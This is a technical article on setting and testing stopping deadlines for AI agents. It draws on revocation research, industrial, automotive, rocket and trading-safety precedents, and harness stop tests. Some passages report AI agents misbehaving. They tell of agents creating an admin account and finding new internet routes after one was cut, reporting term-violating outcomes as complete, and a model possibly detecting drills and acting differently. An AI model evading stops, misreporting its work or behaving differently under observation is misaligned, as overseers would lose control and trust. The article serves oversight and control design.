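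In a smart-home test, a planning agent passed a wrong schedule to an assistant that controlled a lamp, and the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. By then, 7 wrong commands had typically reached the lamp and 13 more could still be prevented, the first of which was due 7.6 seconds after the alert. Blocking the planner's output at that point prevented none of the 13, because the assistant already had the schedule in its memory.

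In the main tests, 99 percent of control commands to the busiest site took 2.3 seconds or less, so an automatic stop aimed at the assistant or the lamp would usually have been in time for all 13. A person who took 12 seconds, as in the invoice example, would have been too late for at least the first.

### Why withdrawing a permission doesn't end delegated work

If halting agents one by one is unreliable, an operator might instead withdraw the permission they all act under. Revoking a password or an access token is quick and doesn't need the model's cooperation. But *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that work can continue after the permission that started it has been revoked.

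In their central example, a worker serves two customers, A and B. An agent acting for A has reserved something with an outside provider and queued a message asking the worker to complete the deal. The operator then cancels A's task, revokes A's token and sees the agent's process exit. All three measures succeed, but the message is still in the queue, so the worker picks it up and turns the reservation into a purchase.

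Each measure worked as intended. The cancellation reached one task, and both A2A and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out. The exit ended one process. The revocation made one token useless, but a token may already have been used to create a second token, start a scheduled job, or authorise an operation that doesn't check the token again when it commits. Similarly, the administrator account that an agent created at OpenAI in July still existed hours after responders began stopping the runs.

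Removing the shared worker would prevent A's purchase but also end B's legitimate work. If the worker stays, A's unfinished work might continue under B's name. Zhu and Wang allow work to continue only if the system explicitly moves it to a permission that is sufficient without A's.

The operator needs quiescence, the state in which no work started under the withdrawn permission can still produce an effect. In the proposed procedure, a central ledger first retires the permission so that nobody can issue new tokens or tasks under it. Every service that can produce an effect then installs a fence, a check that refuses anything that depends on the retired permission. Each service also has to account for every item it accepted earlier as ended, committed before the fence was installed, or moved to another valid permission.

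Work can remain even when every service correctly reports that it has none. One service may report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and another may report an empty inbox just before that message arrives. The procedure therefore matches every handover between services against a record of its receipt.

The result is one of three: the system is quiescent, it is known not to be, or the evidence is insufficient. A lack of response from a service never counts as evidence of quiescence, however long the operator waits. A service can contribute to a finding of quiescence only if it offers a way to query its state, a fence, an expiry date or a final receipt.

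Zhu and Wang tested the design in 17 scripted scenarios without real outside providers, and all 17 came out as expected. An effect that was already scheduled still went through in two runs that used cancellation alone and in one that retired the permission but installed no fences. Fences blocked the effect in four runs, including one after a restart. These results support the logic of the procedure, but they are weaker evidence that an operator could use it soon, because payment, mail and cloud providers would have to offer the fences and receipts.

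Quiescence also does not undo any effects. An effect that a service accepted before installing its fence remains in force, and the service may still be completing it afterwards. An operator who stops an agent by withdrawing its permission should therefore measure L until the last service installs its fence. If a token becomes invalid after one second, four services install their fences within three seconds and a fifth takes 40, then L is at least 40 seconds, plus the time that passed before anyone gave the order. If the fifth service has no fence and gives no receipts, the operator has no basis for declaring a deadline for effects that pass through it.

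## How do engineers set stopping times for machines, plants, rockets and trading systems?

Long before AI agents existed, engineers were calculating how fast a stop must be. They measure the whole delay, including the part before anything visibly slows down, and compare it with the time available before the hazard causes harm. When a stop is too slow, they often allow more time for it instead of making it faster, by moving a guard further away or setting a boundary that triggers the stop earlier.

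### Where to put a guard

Many factory machines have a light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening through which a worker could reach the dangerous part. Breaking a beam stops the machine, but the hand keeps moving in the meantime, so the curtain has to stand some way in front of the hazard. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the standard ISO 13855, defines the separation distance, S, as the minimum distance that keeps any part of the body from reaching the hazard before the dangerous function ends. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula as

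S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

K is the approach speed, which is 2,000 mm per second for a reaching arm and 1,600 for a walking person. T is the time from when the sensor reacts until the machine is safe. D_DS is how far a hand can get past the curtain before the sensor reacts, and Z covers factors such as measurement error and a weakening brake. The previous edition used a single added distance, C, instead of D_DS and Z.

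Suppose D_DS and Z add up to 100 mm, and T is 0.30 seconds. The arm speed gives a distance of 700 mm. Because this is more than 500 mm, the standard allows the lower speed of 1,600 mm per second, as long as the result doesn't fall below 500 mm. The minimum distance is then 1,600 × 0.30 + 100 = 580 mm, and the engineer fixes the guard at 600 mm.

Over the next few years the brake wears and T rises to 0.45 seconds. The required distance is now 1,600 × 0.45 + 100 = 820 mm. The machine still stops every time someone breaks a beam, so a worker who tests it by waving a stick through the curtain will see nothing wrong. But at the assumed speed, a hand covers the available 500 mm in 0.31 seconds and arrives 0.14 seconds before the machine is safe.

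In this example, the intervention window, W, is 0.31 seconds, which the engineer set by choosing where to mount the curtain. Mounting it at 600 mm left a margin of about a hundredth of a second. At 900 mm, the worn brake would have had enough time.

T has to cover everything between the sensor and the safe state. Engineers can calculate it by adding the control system's response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance, or they can measure it ten times and use the highest result. T ends when the machine has achieved the intended reduction in risk. ISO notes that this can happen while some parts are still moving, just as the payment gateway can prevent harm before everything has halted.

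US law has a shorter formula for mechanical power presses, which stamp parts out of metal. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide from the US workplace safety agency, gives the distance as 63 inches per second (the same 1,600 mm) multiplied by the stopping time of the press. The guide points out that this leaves out several delays, and adds a fuller formula from an industry standard:

D = K × (Ts + Tc + Tr + Tbm) + Dpf

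Here Ts is the stopping time of the press, Tc and Tr are the response times of the control system and the light curtain, Tbm is an allowance for variation in the stopping time, and Dpf is the distance a hand travels before the curtain detects it. In an invented example, a press that stops in 0.20 seconds needs 12.6 inches under the short formula. If the other three times are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04 seconds and the hand travels 2 inches before detection, the fuller formula gives 20.3 inches. The three added times total only 0.09 seconds but account for most of the difference.

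Once the clutch of a full-revolution press engages, the press completes its stroke whatever the operator does, so the commit point comes before the die has moved. Since a stop can't protect the operator, distance has to. The operator starts the press by pushing two buttons at once, one with each hand, and the law requires the buttons to be far enough from the die that it closes before a hand could reach it. If the clutch can engage at only one point in each turn, the worst case is a full turn waiting for it to engage and half a turn closing the die. At one turn per second that takes 1.5 seconds, and the buttons have to be 94.5 inches (2.4 metres) away. With four engaging points, the wait is at most a quarter of a turn, and 47 inches is enough.

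All these distances depend on stopping time, which changes with load and wear. J. J. Keller's *Machine Guarding*, which reproduces an appendix to the press rule, advises measuring it with the heaviest upper die the employer plans to use. OSHA describes a portable instrument for rechecking it periodically. For presses that start by themselves when the operator's hand leaves the light curtain, federal regulation *29 CFR 1910.217(h)* requires a brake monitor that blocks further strokes once the stopping time becomes too long for the distance.

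A press like this stops after every stroke, so the monitor gets a new measurement each time, which few other safety controls allow. The monitor can't protect a worker whose hand is inside during the first slow stop, so the Tbm allowance covers that case.

The formulas also depend on assumptions about people. ISO excludes running, jumping and falling, covers only people aged 14 and over, and justifies the speeds it assumes by long practical experience. Engineers must consider whether someone could reach over, under or around the guard, which is manageable because human arm length varies little.

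### Chemical plants and cars

In a chemical plant, the hazard is usually a process that drifts out of control. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in such plants, uses a measure called the process safety time. This is the time from a failure in the process or its ordinary control system to the hazardous event if the safety system does not act.

Suppose a reactor loses its cooling and its vessel would rupture 120 seconds later without intervention. The pressure takes 70 seconds to reach the level that triggers the safety system. The system then takes 1 second to process the reading and 25 seconds to close the feed valve, and the pressure keeps rising for another 10 seconds. The total is 106 seconds, so the design works with 14 seconds to spare. A supplier who quoted only the valve's 25 seconds would make the design look far safer than it is.

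A common rule of thumb is that the safety system should take no more than half the process safety time, which in this case means 60 seconds. A faster valve can't achieve that, because detection alone takes 70 seconds. The engineer could instead set the system to react at a lower pressure, which the reactor reaches after 20 seconds. This reduces the total to 56 seconds, but the plant will shut down more often for disturbances that would have passed by themselves.

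The process safety time starts before W, which begins at the first detectable sign of the failure. If the failure stays undetectable for 15 seconds, W is 105 seconds. The safety system's delay is also 15 seconds shorter when measured from that sign, so the margin is the same either way.

Car makers use a much shorter interval of the same kind. In ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, the fault tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system must detect the fault and reach a safe state within this interval. Suppose a faulty steering motor could push a car out of its lane in 300 milliseconds. Electronics that detect the fault in 80 milliseconds and cut the motor's power in another 120 will prevent this. Drivers play no part in such a stop because even the fastest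 average takeover times are longer than half a second.

The same standard uses "controllability" in a different sense, to mean how well the people involved, mainly drivers, can avoid a particular harm by reacting in time. Engineers assign each hazardous situation to one of four classes. The easiest is "controllable in general". In the second, at least 99 percent of people can usually avoid the harm; in the third, at least 90 percent can; and in the hardest, fewer than 90 percent can. Other things being equal, the harder the harm is to avoid, the stricter the requirements on the electronics.

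The faulty steering motor would probably fall into the hardest class, because hardly anyone could correct it in time. A controllability contract for the same fault could still hold, because the electronics stop the motor in 200 milliseconds. "Good controllability" in an automated system can therefore mean that the stop works in time or that people nearby can respond in time, so readers should ask which one a claim refers to.

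### Drawing a boundary for a rocket

US launch rules allow an operator to protect the public through flight abort, which usually means destroying a rocket that has gone off course or cutting its thrust. The operator defines flight safety limits, and an abort system must abort the flight when the rocket violates one. The current flight abort rule, included in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, requires these limits to account for the delay between a violation and the activation of the abort system, and the uncertainty in that delay.

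*Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), Federal Aviation Administration guidance on one accepted way to comply, counts the delay until the abort takes effect. Many limits concern the instantaneous impact point, roughly where the rocket would come down if its thrust ended now. After a destruct command, the delay ends when this point stops moving. After a command to cut thrust, it ends when net thrust reaches zero, so the delay includes the time the engine takes to shut down.

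The table gives an invented worked example in which the impact point of a failing rocket moves towards a town at 2 km per second.

| Source of delay (seconds) | Safety officer on the ground | Automatic system on board |
|---|---|---|
| Determining the rocket's position | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Processing the data | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Deciding | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Sending the command | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Ending the thrust | 0.5 | 0.5 |
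| Allowance for uncertainty | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Movement of the impact point | 10 km | 2.8 km |

The boundary must lie at least 10 km before the last acceptable impact point with a safety officer, or 2.8 km with the automatic system, plus an allowance for the spread of the debris. A slower stop can be as safe as a faster one, but it leaves the rocket less room to fly.

The FAA recommends diagramming every step and measuring its delay to a tenth of a second or better. It says the total delay for automatic systems typically has a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. A person usually adds the largest and least certain delay. The operator should estimate it from studies in which safety officers respond to different kinds of simulated failure with noisy data. Officers tend to take longer when the flight looked normal beforehand, much like the programmers who missed silent defects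 after a run of correct work. Some officers train to act before the rocket crosses the limit, which can make their effective delay negative.

To find out where the boundary can go, engineers simulate rockets that turn off course as fast as physically possible. For each path, they identify the last moment when the operator could end the flight and the debris would still miss populated areas. The operator must act before this point of no return.

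The boundary also can't be too close to the planned route, because the system would then destroy rockets that could still complete a useful mission. The guidance suggests leaving at least as much room as a failing rocket could cover in a chosen time, such as 5 seconds. The limits must not lead to aborts that put the public at greater risk than continued flight, as an abort over a city might.

When an operator loses all tracking data, the rocket may be flying normally with a broken transmitter, or it may be heading for a town. Under the guidance, a countdown starts when the data disappear and ends the flight if none return, without anyone having to determine which is happening. The countdown should be too short for the rocket to reach a forbidden area, but long enough to allow for ordinary communication gaps if the flight had been normal.

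The rules also cover threats to the abort system. If a rocket shakes more violently than its abort equipment can withstand, the flight has to end while the equipment still works, even if the rocket is still in its corridor. Under a comparable rule, the theft of OpenAI's monitoring credentials would have been a reason to stop its agents at once.

Safety officers often have a rule for flight that is "obviously erratic", but the FAA does not let operators rely on it in a safety analysis because nobody can say exactly when a rocket has broken it. For the same reason, nobody could assign the rule a delay. The analysis must also include flights on which the abort system fails, weighted by the probability of that failure.

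After each flight, the operator must compare its assumptions with the recorded data and resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again. An earlier rule, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 417.223 Flight hazard area analysis* (2012), listed each source of delay, from tracking and display systems to variation in the official's reaction time. According to the FAA's *Legacy Regulations*, the agency removed that rule in March 2026. Most of the detail is now in guidance, so an operator may propose another method but must still account for the delay.

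### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Trading is closer to the case of AI agents because the hazard is software that acts faster than people can follow. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop its own order router and lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

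The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. This left Power Peg without a working stop, which did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the function.

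In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders that reached this server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market no matter how many had already been filled. The router produced 4 million trades, totaling 397 million shares, from 212 customer orders.

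The first detectable sign came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system sent staff the first of 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Counted from the first e-mail, W for the first bad trade was 89 minutes, since the market opened at 9:30, and L was about 134 minutes.

Senior staff noticed the unusual positions as soon as the market opened, so most of the delay came from the time they took to understand the problem and act. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened and fell behind when volume was high. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to memorize them.

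Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together, at an average of almost $2.5 million a second. A limit that blocked orders at $2 million might therefore have acted within about a second. Certain strategies elsewhere in the firm shut down automatically when they exceeded their limits.

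Staff tried to find and repair the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. If the losses had grown evenly, each minute would have cost about $10 million, and disconnecting the router after five minutes would have saved around $400 million. The losses may not have grown evenly, because they also depended on share prices. Still, disconnecting first and investigating afterwards would have been much cheaper. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

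Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, but it mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider that the monitoring tool could not prevent an order. In October 2011, another of its systems had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for the same weakness elsewhere.

### Blocking orders and timing alerts

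Rule 15c3-5, the US rule that Knight broke, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. It sets no time limit for a stop. The SEC objected that Knight had no adequate control immediately before orders went to the market. A check there examines every order before its commit point, so it doesn't depend on how quickly anyone notices a problem. Brokers must also review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as the first enforcement action under the rule.

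The European Union's rules for firms that trade by algorithm, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, set a time for one part of the stop path: real-time alerts must come within five seconds of the relevant event. Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, and must limit the price, value and volume of orders before sending them.

At its average rate of almost 1,500 trades a second, Knight's router would have made over 7,000 trades in the five seconds allowed for an alert. The person who receives the alert then has to decide what to do, and the regulation specifies no number of seconds for that decision. A kill function cancels waiting orders but does not reverse completed trades. The firm also has to block the faulty router, which can otherwise keep sending new orders. The limits on outgoing orders are probably the stronger protection against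 a fault like Knight's, with alerts and the kill function for errors that stay within those limits.

### What carries over to AI agents

Engineers' practice of measuring the total stopping time applies directly to AI systems. So does their use of margins, whether extra millimetres of distance or a boundary drawn a few kilometres early, as long as the margins allow for slow stops and not just average ones.

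Retesting may matter even more for agents than for machines. A brake usually wears gradually, so an inspection every few months has a fair chance of catching the wear. Software can lose its stop in a single update, as Power Peg did, and show no symptom until the stop is needed. A scheduled inspection would miss the fault until the next inspection date, so the operator has to retest after every change that could affect the stop.

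Nobody has a constant for AI agents comparable to the physical limits engineers use for machines and rockets. A person's hand approaches a machine at a speed that hasn't changed in living memory, and engineers can calculate how sharply a rocket can turn. The next AI model, however, may act several times faster than the current one, and a new tool or password can suddenly bring a hazard within an agent's reach. The services an agent uses may limit its speed, for instance by accepting only a certain number of payments a minute. The operator can rely on such a limit only where it exists and the agent cannot bypass it.

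The hazards of AI systems are also less stable than those of machines. The designer of a light curtain can list the ways around it, because a worker's reach is limited and the worker has no reason to look for a gap in the formula. When OpenAI's agents lost one route to the internet, they soon found another, and a safety margin measured for the first route would have been useless for the second.

Taking the highest of ten measured stopping times makes sense for a machine whose stops differ by a few milliseconds. But if 1 stop in 100 is dangerously slow because the person on duty was looking elsewhere, ten measurements have only about a 10 percent chance of including such a stop.

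## How is a stopping deadline for an AI agent set and tested?

Since nobody has a fixed upper limit on how fast an agent can act, an operator has to measure both the window and the stop on the actual system. The work has six steps:

1. List the effects that the stop must prevent, and find the shortest intervention window for each.
2. Name the event that starts the clock.
3. Measure every part of the stop path, and the whole path, under heavy load.
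4. Set the deadline D above the slowest measured stop, with a margin, and check that it is still shorter than the window.
5. Write down the promise and the conditions under which it holds.
6. Test whether the effects really stop, and repeat the test after each change.

### Windows and clocks

A single run can contain several windows. *MobileGrail* (2026), which develops small safety models for agents that operate phone apps, gives the example of an agent that discloses data without permission and then makes an unauthorised transfer. A stop that prevents the transfer may come too late for the disclosure, so the operator has to time each event's window separately.

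The shortest window can be far below the average. If a gateway captures payments in a batch once a minute, the average payment waits 30 seconds, but one that arrives just before the batch has almost no window. Past records will show some of these short cases, but the fastest possible commit may not have happened yet, so the operator should also ask the outside service for its minimum window.

The clock should start at an event a machine can record, such as a mismatch between two account numbers. "The agent behaves oddly" is not a usable starting point, for the same reason that the FAA doesn't accept "obviously erratic" in a safety analysis. *AIR* (2026), a system for handling agent incidents, measures the time from a triggered rule to the finding that an incident has occurred, and separately the time needed to contain the incident and repair the damage. Separate figures help an operator see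 which part to improve. However, L has to start at the first detectable sign, which may come before any rule is triggered.

When software checks for problems at intervals, it is easy to underestimate how late it can respond. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a study of agents that play video games, describes the worst case for an agent that captures the screen every 2 seconds and takes 2 seconds to choose a response. If a sign of trouble appears just after one capture, the agent does not capture it for almost 2 seconds and takes another 2 to respond, so the total delay is nearly twice the length of the cycle.

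### Measuring under load

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured one part of a stop path on Amazon's cloud. The broker controls changes to a company's cloud systems and checks every 5 seconds whether someone has withdrawn permission. After a withdrawal, it took an average of 2.6 seconds, and at most 5.2 seconds, to start refusing all requests.

When the researchers sent one request at a time, the broker's checks on a firewall change added a median of 137 milliseconds, and at least 284 milliseconds in the slowest 1 percent of cases. When they sent many at once, throughput peaked at 240 requests a second, and beyond that Amazon's service for temporary credentials began to reject requests. An agent that has gone wrong may be flooding the services the stop depends on, so an operator should measure how long the stop takes while many agents are busy.

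Delays can also grow during a session. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested language models that pass a person's commands to a humanoid robot. With GPT-4o-mini, the median command took 4.4 seconds, but 1 in 20 took more than 13 seconds. In one run with a Claude model, the typical delay rose from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85 seconds late in it, so a drill in the first few minutes would have missed the problem. The delay grew because the model reprocessed the whole conversation each time, and the conversation kept getting longer. Storing the processed text avoided most of this.

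### Why adding the medians gives the wrong total

*Agentic RDZ* (Nguyen, Gemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports response times for AI agents that manage a radio test network and have to reduce transmissions that would interfere with a satellite ground station. Over ten trials, the median times for detecting the interference, choosing a remedy, applying it and verifying the result added up to 73.74 seconds. This total is a reasonable summary of a typical case, but an operator can't tell from it how long a slow case would take.

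Suppose a stop path has three parts, and each independently takes 2 seconds nine times in ten and 20 seconds otherwise. The median and the 90th percentile are both 2 seconds for each part, so adding up either one gives 6 seconds. But all three parts are fast together only 73 percent of the time (0.9³), and in the other 27 percent the stop takes at least 24 seconds.

This calculation assumes that the delays are independent. Under that assumption, a stop with a 30-second window fails when two or more parts are slow, which happens 2.8 percent of the time. If one overloaded network slows all three parts together, the stop takes 60 seconds one time in ten, and the failure rate rises to 10 percent. Linked delays seem likely in a real emergency, because a faulty agent may set off dozens of alerts that slow the monitoring software and give the person more to read.

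An operator who can only measure the parts of the stopping path separately can still set a conservative time limit for the whole path by adding the limits for each part. If each of four parts exceeds its own limit at most once in 400 stops, the whole path exceeds the sum of the limits at most 4 times in 400, even if the delays are correlated.

Timing whole stops is better, and it also avoids counting the same seconds twice when parts overlap. For example, a person may start reading while the monitor is still gathering evidence. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) makes the same point about the time an agent needs to reach an authorised action, and measures that time from a log of events with start and finish times.

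### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent orders spare parts through a supplier's website, and an order commits when the website releases it to the warehouse. The operator lists three effects.

| Effect | First detectable sign | Shortest window (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering parts | The quantity is more than ten times the usual | 90 |
| E-mailing the supplier | Software flags the text of the message | 4 |
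| Deleting an order record | None before the deletion | 0 |

The 90 seconds is the shortest window in 2,000 past orders. A person can't reliably act within 4 seconds, so the operator leaves e-mails and deletions out of the contract and removes the agent's permission for both.

For orders, the operator runs 300 drills at twice the load of the busiest hour, spread over three months and several members of staff.

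| Part of the stop path (seconds) | Median | Slowest of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises the alert | 6 | 14 |
| Person reads, decides and presses stop | 15 | 44 |
| Command reaches the supplier's website | 1 | 9 |
| Website blocks the order | 2 | 8 |
| Sum of the parts | 24 | 75 |
| Whole stop, timed from start to end | 27 | 66 |

The sum of the medians is too low even for a typical stop. The sum of the slowest times is longer than any stop in the drills, because no drill was slow in every part. The slowest whole stop in 300 independent drills took 66 seconds, so the operator can conclude with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 stop in 100 will take longer. The operator adds 14 seconds for conditions that the drills missed and declares D = 80 seconds, 10 seconds less than the shortest window.

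The window is also uncertain. By the same reasoning, at most about 0.15 percent of orders commit in under 90 seconds. The chance of a breach is therefore at most about 1.15 percent. Each of the two limits holds with 95 percent confidence, so the operator can be at least 90 percent confident that both hold.

A few weeks later, the company saves money by having the monitor check orders every 30 seconds instead of every 5. A sign can now go unnoticed for up to 25 seconds longer, so the slowest stop could take about 91 seconds. The contract no longer holds, even though the stop button, the website and the staff are the same. A new model, tool or password, or an update by the supplier, can also break the contract, so the operator should repeat the drills after any of these changes.

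When the contract covers work that takes time to shut down, the operator has to reserve time for the shutdown. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes an agent that runs cloud jobs within a budget and must close the contract by a fixed time. The contract reserves enough time and money to stop the jobs, and the agent can't use that reserve for anything else. Suppose a shutdown takes up to 4 minutes, a control program checks the remaining time and money once a minute, and the jobs cost at most $3 a minute. The program must then begin the shutdown at the first check that finds less than 5 minutes or less than $15 left.

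### What a declaration contains

A deadline is of little use without its conditions. The ordering agent's declaration might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Effects covered | Orders through the supplier's website, but no orders by telephone or e-mail |
| Start of the clock | The order record first shows a quantity above ten times the usual |
| Deadline and probability | 80 seconds in at least 99 stops out of 100 |
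| Load | Up to 40 agents and 200 orders an hour |
| People | One trained buyer on duty on weekdays from 8:00 to 18:00, with at most two open alerts. The agent places no orders at other times |
| If nobody answers | Software blocks the order 45 seconds after the alert |
| If the stop path fails | The website refuses all orders after 5 seconds without contact, and the head of purchasing takes over |
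| Validity | Until anyone changes the model, its tools and permissions, the monitor, the website or the staffing |

The entries about people are the easiest to leave vague. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a contract for high-risk agents that specifies an accountable role, an owner of the safe fallback, a response deadline, the queue length and the reviewers' workload. Naming a person who is too busy to answer in time doesn't satisfy the contract. If a required review misses its deadline, the system must postpone the action or stop, and must never treat silence as approval.

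The queue can delay answers even when everyone is at their desk. If the buyer needs 15 seconds per alert and three arrive together, the third gets its answer after 45 seconds. This is why the declaration allows only two open alerts.

The stop path can also fail because the gate loses contact with whoever gives the orders. The broker on Amazon's cloud refuses all requests if its permission service does not respond for 5 seconds. This worked every time in tests with simulated network failures. However, an outage of the broker blocks every agent's changes, including harmless ones. That is acceptable for an agent that handles spare parts but may not be for one that controls a patient's medication, where doing nothing can also cause harm. In that case, someone has to be ready to take over the task, and the declaration should name that person.

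For agents that act many times a second, it helps to set a maximum number of effects as well as a time limit. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compares ways of withdrawing an agent's permission. If a credential expires after a fixed time, the number of actions the agent can carry out after the withdrawal is at most its actions per second multiplied by the credential's lifetime in seconds. The broker's temporary Amazon credentials last at least 900 seconds, so an agent that could use one for 10 actions a second might carry out 9,000. If each credential allows only 50 actions, the limit is 50. If a new model made the agent twice as fast, it might carry out 18,000 actions with the temporary Amazon credential, but the 50-action limit would stay the same.

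### Looking for the effect itself

A stop test has to check for effects in the outside service where they occur. The tester can run the agent against a test copy of the service that logs and numbers each effect as it commits, much as the probes in *Stop Means Stop* logged theirs, or can ask the real service afterwards what it received. The tester can't rely on the agent's own messages instead. In one comparison in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), 23 outcomes violated the agreed terms, and the agents reported all of them as complete. When agents were given the exact terms, violations fell to 8, but the agents still reported 6 of those as complete.

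Nguyen and colleagues used a better check. After their system restricted a transmitter, it took a separate radio measurement instead of assuming that the command had worked. In the trial they report in detail, interference fell from 6.75 times the permitted level to about half the permitted level.

The tester also has to wait long enough to catch late actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a worker hasn't necessarily shut down when its time-limited permission expires. A computer short of memory may pause the worker and let it continue after the permission has expired, or a request sent before the expiry may arrive afterwards. In a good test, the tester deliberately pauses a worker, issues the stop, lets the permission expire and then resumes the worker.

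A stop may also arrive after the system has accepted a request but before the effect commits. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a central register that puts requests and withdrawals into a single order. If the register accepts a request before the withdrawal, the request goes ahead unless the operator has added another check just before the effect. The test should include a stop between acceptance and the effect, because the extra check makes a difference there.

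### The stop test in "Anatomy of an Agent Harness"

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes a stop test in enough detail for others to copy. Joshi built a harness called Crewroom and replaced the model with a script that returns prepared replies. The script can hold a reply back, so the tester can place the stop at an exact point. The tester presses stop in each of these phases:

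- before the harness sends a request to the model
- while the reply is arriving
- while an approval request is open
- during a slow hook, a program that the user has set to run at a fixed point
- while a tool is running
- while the harness waits to retry a failed request.

Joshi repeats the open-approval and slow-hook phases 30 times each because the stop may take effect before or after another event, such as a person clicking "allow", and the order can vary between runs. After every stop, the tester checks that no new tool or model request has started, that no process is still running, that the model receives a true account of what happened, and that the program exits properly.

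The tester counts requests by sequence number, not by timestamp. A request sent in the same millisecond as the stop has the same timestamp, and a test that counts it as coming after the stop will fail at random. Clocks on different machines may also differ by much more than a millisecond. Sequence numbers give only the order of events, so an operator still needs a clock to measure L, preferably the same one at both ends.

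In separate runs of the harness, Joshi used Crewroom in a mode that runs one task without a window and pressed Ctrl-C 4 seconds into a 30-second command. In all three runs, the harness immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and its effect occurred. A test that looked only for new activity would have missed this failure, because no new model request followed the stop. A test that checked for the effect 10 seconds after the stop would also have missed it.

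A timeout failed in a similar way. The harness reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command kept running, produced its effect and kept the task open for 45 seconds. In 15 of 88 runs, processes that tools had started were still alive one second after the harness exited. Joshi didn't measure how long they lasted or whether they did anything.

A more abrupt stop worked better. When Joshi killed the whole harness during a 30-second command, the command also stopped in all three runs. This may not hold for a command that has already passed its work to an outside service.

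Joshi wrote the test, built the harness and scored the results, and nobody outside the project has repeated the test. The Ctrl-C runs don't show how the stop button in Crewroom's window behaves. The runs are convincing examples of what can go wrong, but other harnesses may do better or worse.

Joshi also plants small mistakes in a copy of the program to check that the tests catch them. An operator can check a stop test in the same way by disconnecting the stop control. If the test still passes, it isn't measuring the effect. The tests also have to run in the mode that people use. Crewroom has two modes, and the default tests covered only one, so six test files and 32 recorded baselines for the other had been failing unnoticed.

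### What a clean test proves

Suppose an operator runs n independent trials and finds no late effect. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a late effect | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
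| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A stop that fails 1 time in 20 would pass 30 repeats in a row about one time in five, so Joshi's repeats are good at finding frequent races but can easily miss rare ones. One of Joshi's own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi never found the cause. A single late effect in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the rate of late effects to about 1.6 percent, and the operator shouldn't discard that trial as a fluke.

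The same formula explains the 66 seconds in the worked example. If more than 1 in 100 stops took longer than a given limit, the chance of 300 stops in a row finishing within that limit would be less than 5 percent.

Scripts can run 3,000 trials of the automatic parts overnight, but 300 drills with people take 60 working days at five a day. To support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with people in the stop path, the operator would need about 30,000 drills, which is hardly practical.

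The trials also have to be independent. If the operator runs 30 drills a day for ten days, and the state of the network each day determines whether all 30 succeed, the sample size is effectively ten, not 300. The upper bound is 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

Even a large and varied test covers only the conditions in it. The broker let no unauthorised change through when its developers injected nine kinds of fault, 1,000 times each. By the formula, the failure rate for each fault is below 0.3 percent. But sending the same kind of forged request 1,000 times mostly tests the same lines of code, and that bound can't be applied to a tenth kind of fault. In Zabolotnii's tests, the proposed gates let through 35 of 79 injected failures when a model from another company wrote new test cases blind, which Zabolotnii attributes to missing detectors.

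The bound also doesn't apply to a system that behaves differently under test. A model that can detect a drill might stop 300 times in drills and carry on during real work. For a gate, the operator can avoid this problem by replacing the model with a script that sends forbidden requests by every known route, so that the result doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. That won't work for an in-band stop, because the test is whether the model itself complies. At least some drills should also come without warning, because staff who expect one are probably at their desks and alert.

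### Four stop controls compared

The final table applies the ordering agent's contract to four controls, again with invented results. All times run from the first detectable sign. The suspicious order is already with the supplier and will commit at 90 seconds unless something blocks it. A control passes only if no covered order can commit after 80 seconds. The test ignores anything the agent says about stopping. Munirathinam similarly scored further commands separately from whether the agent acknowledged the halt.

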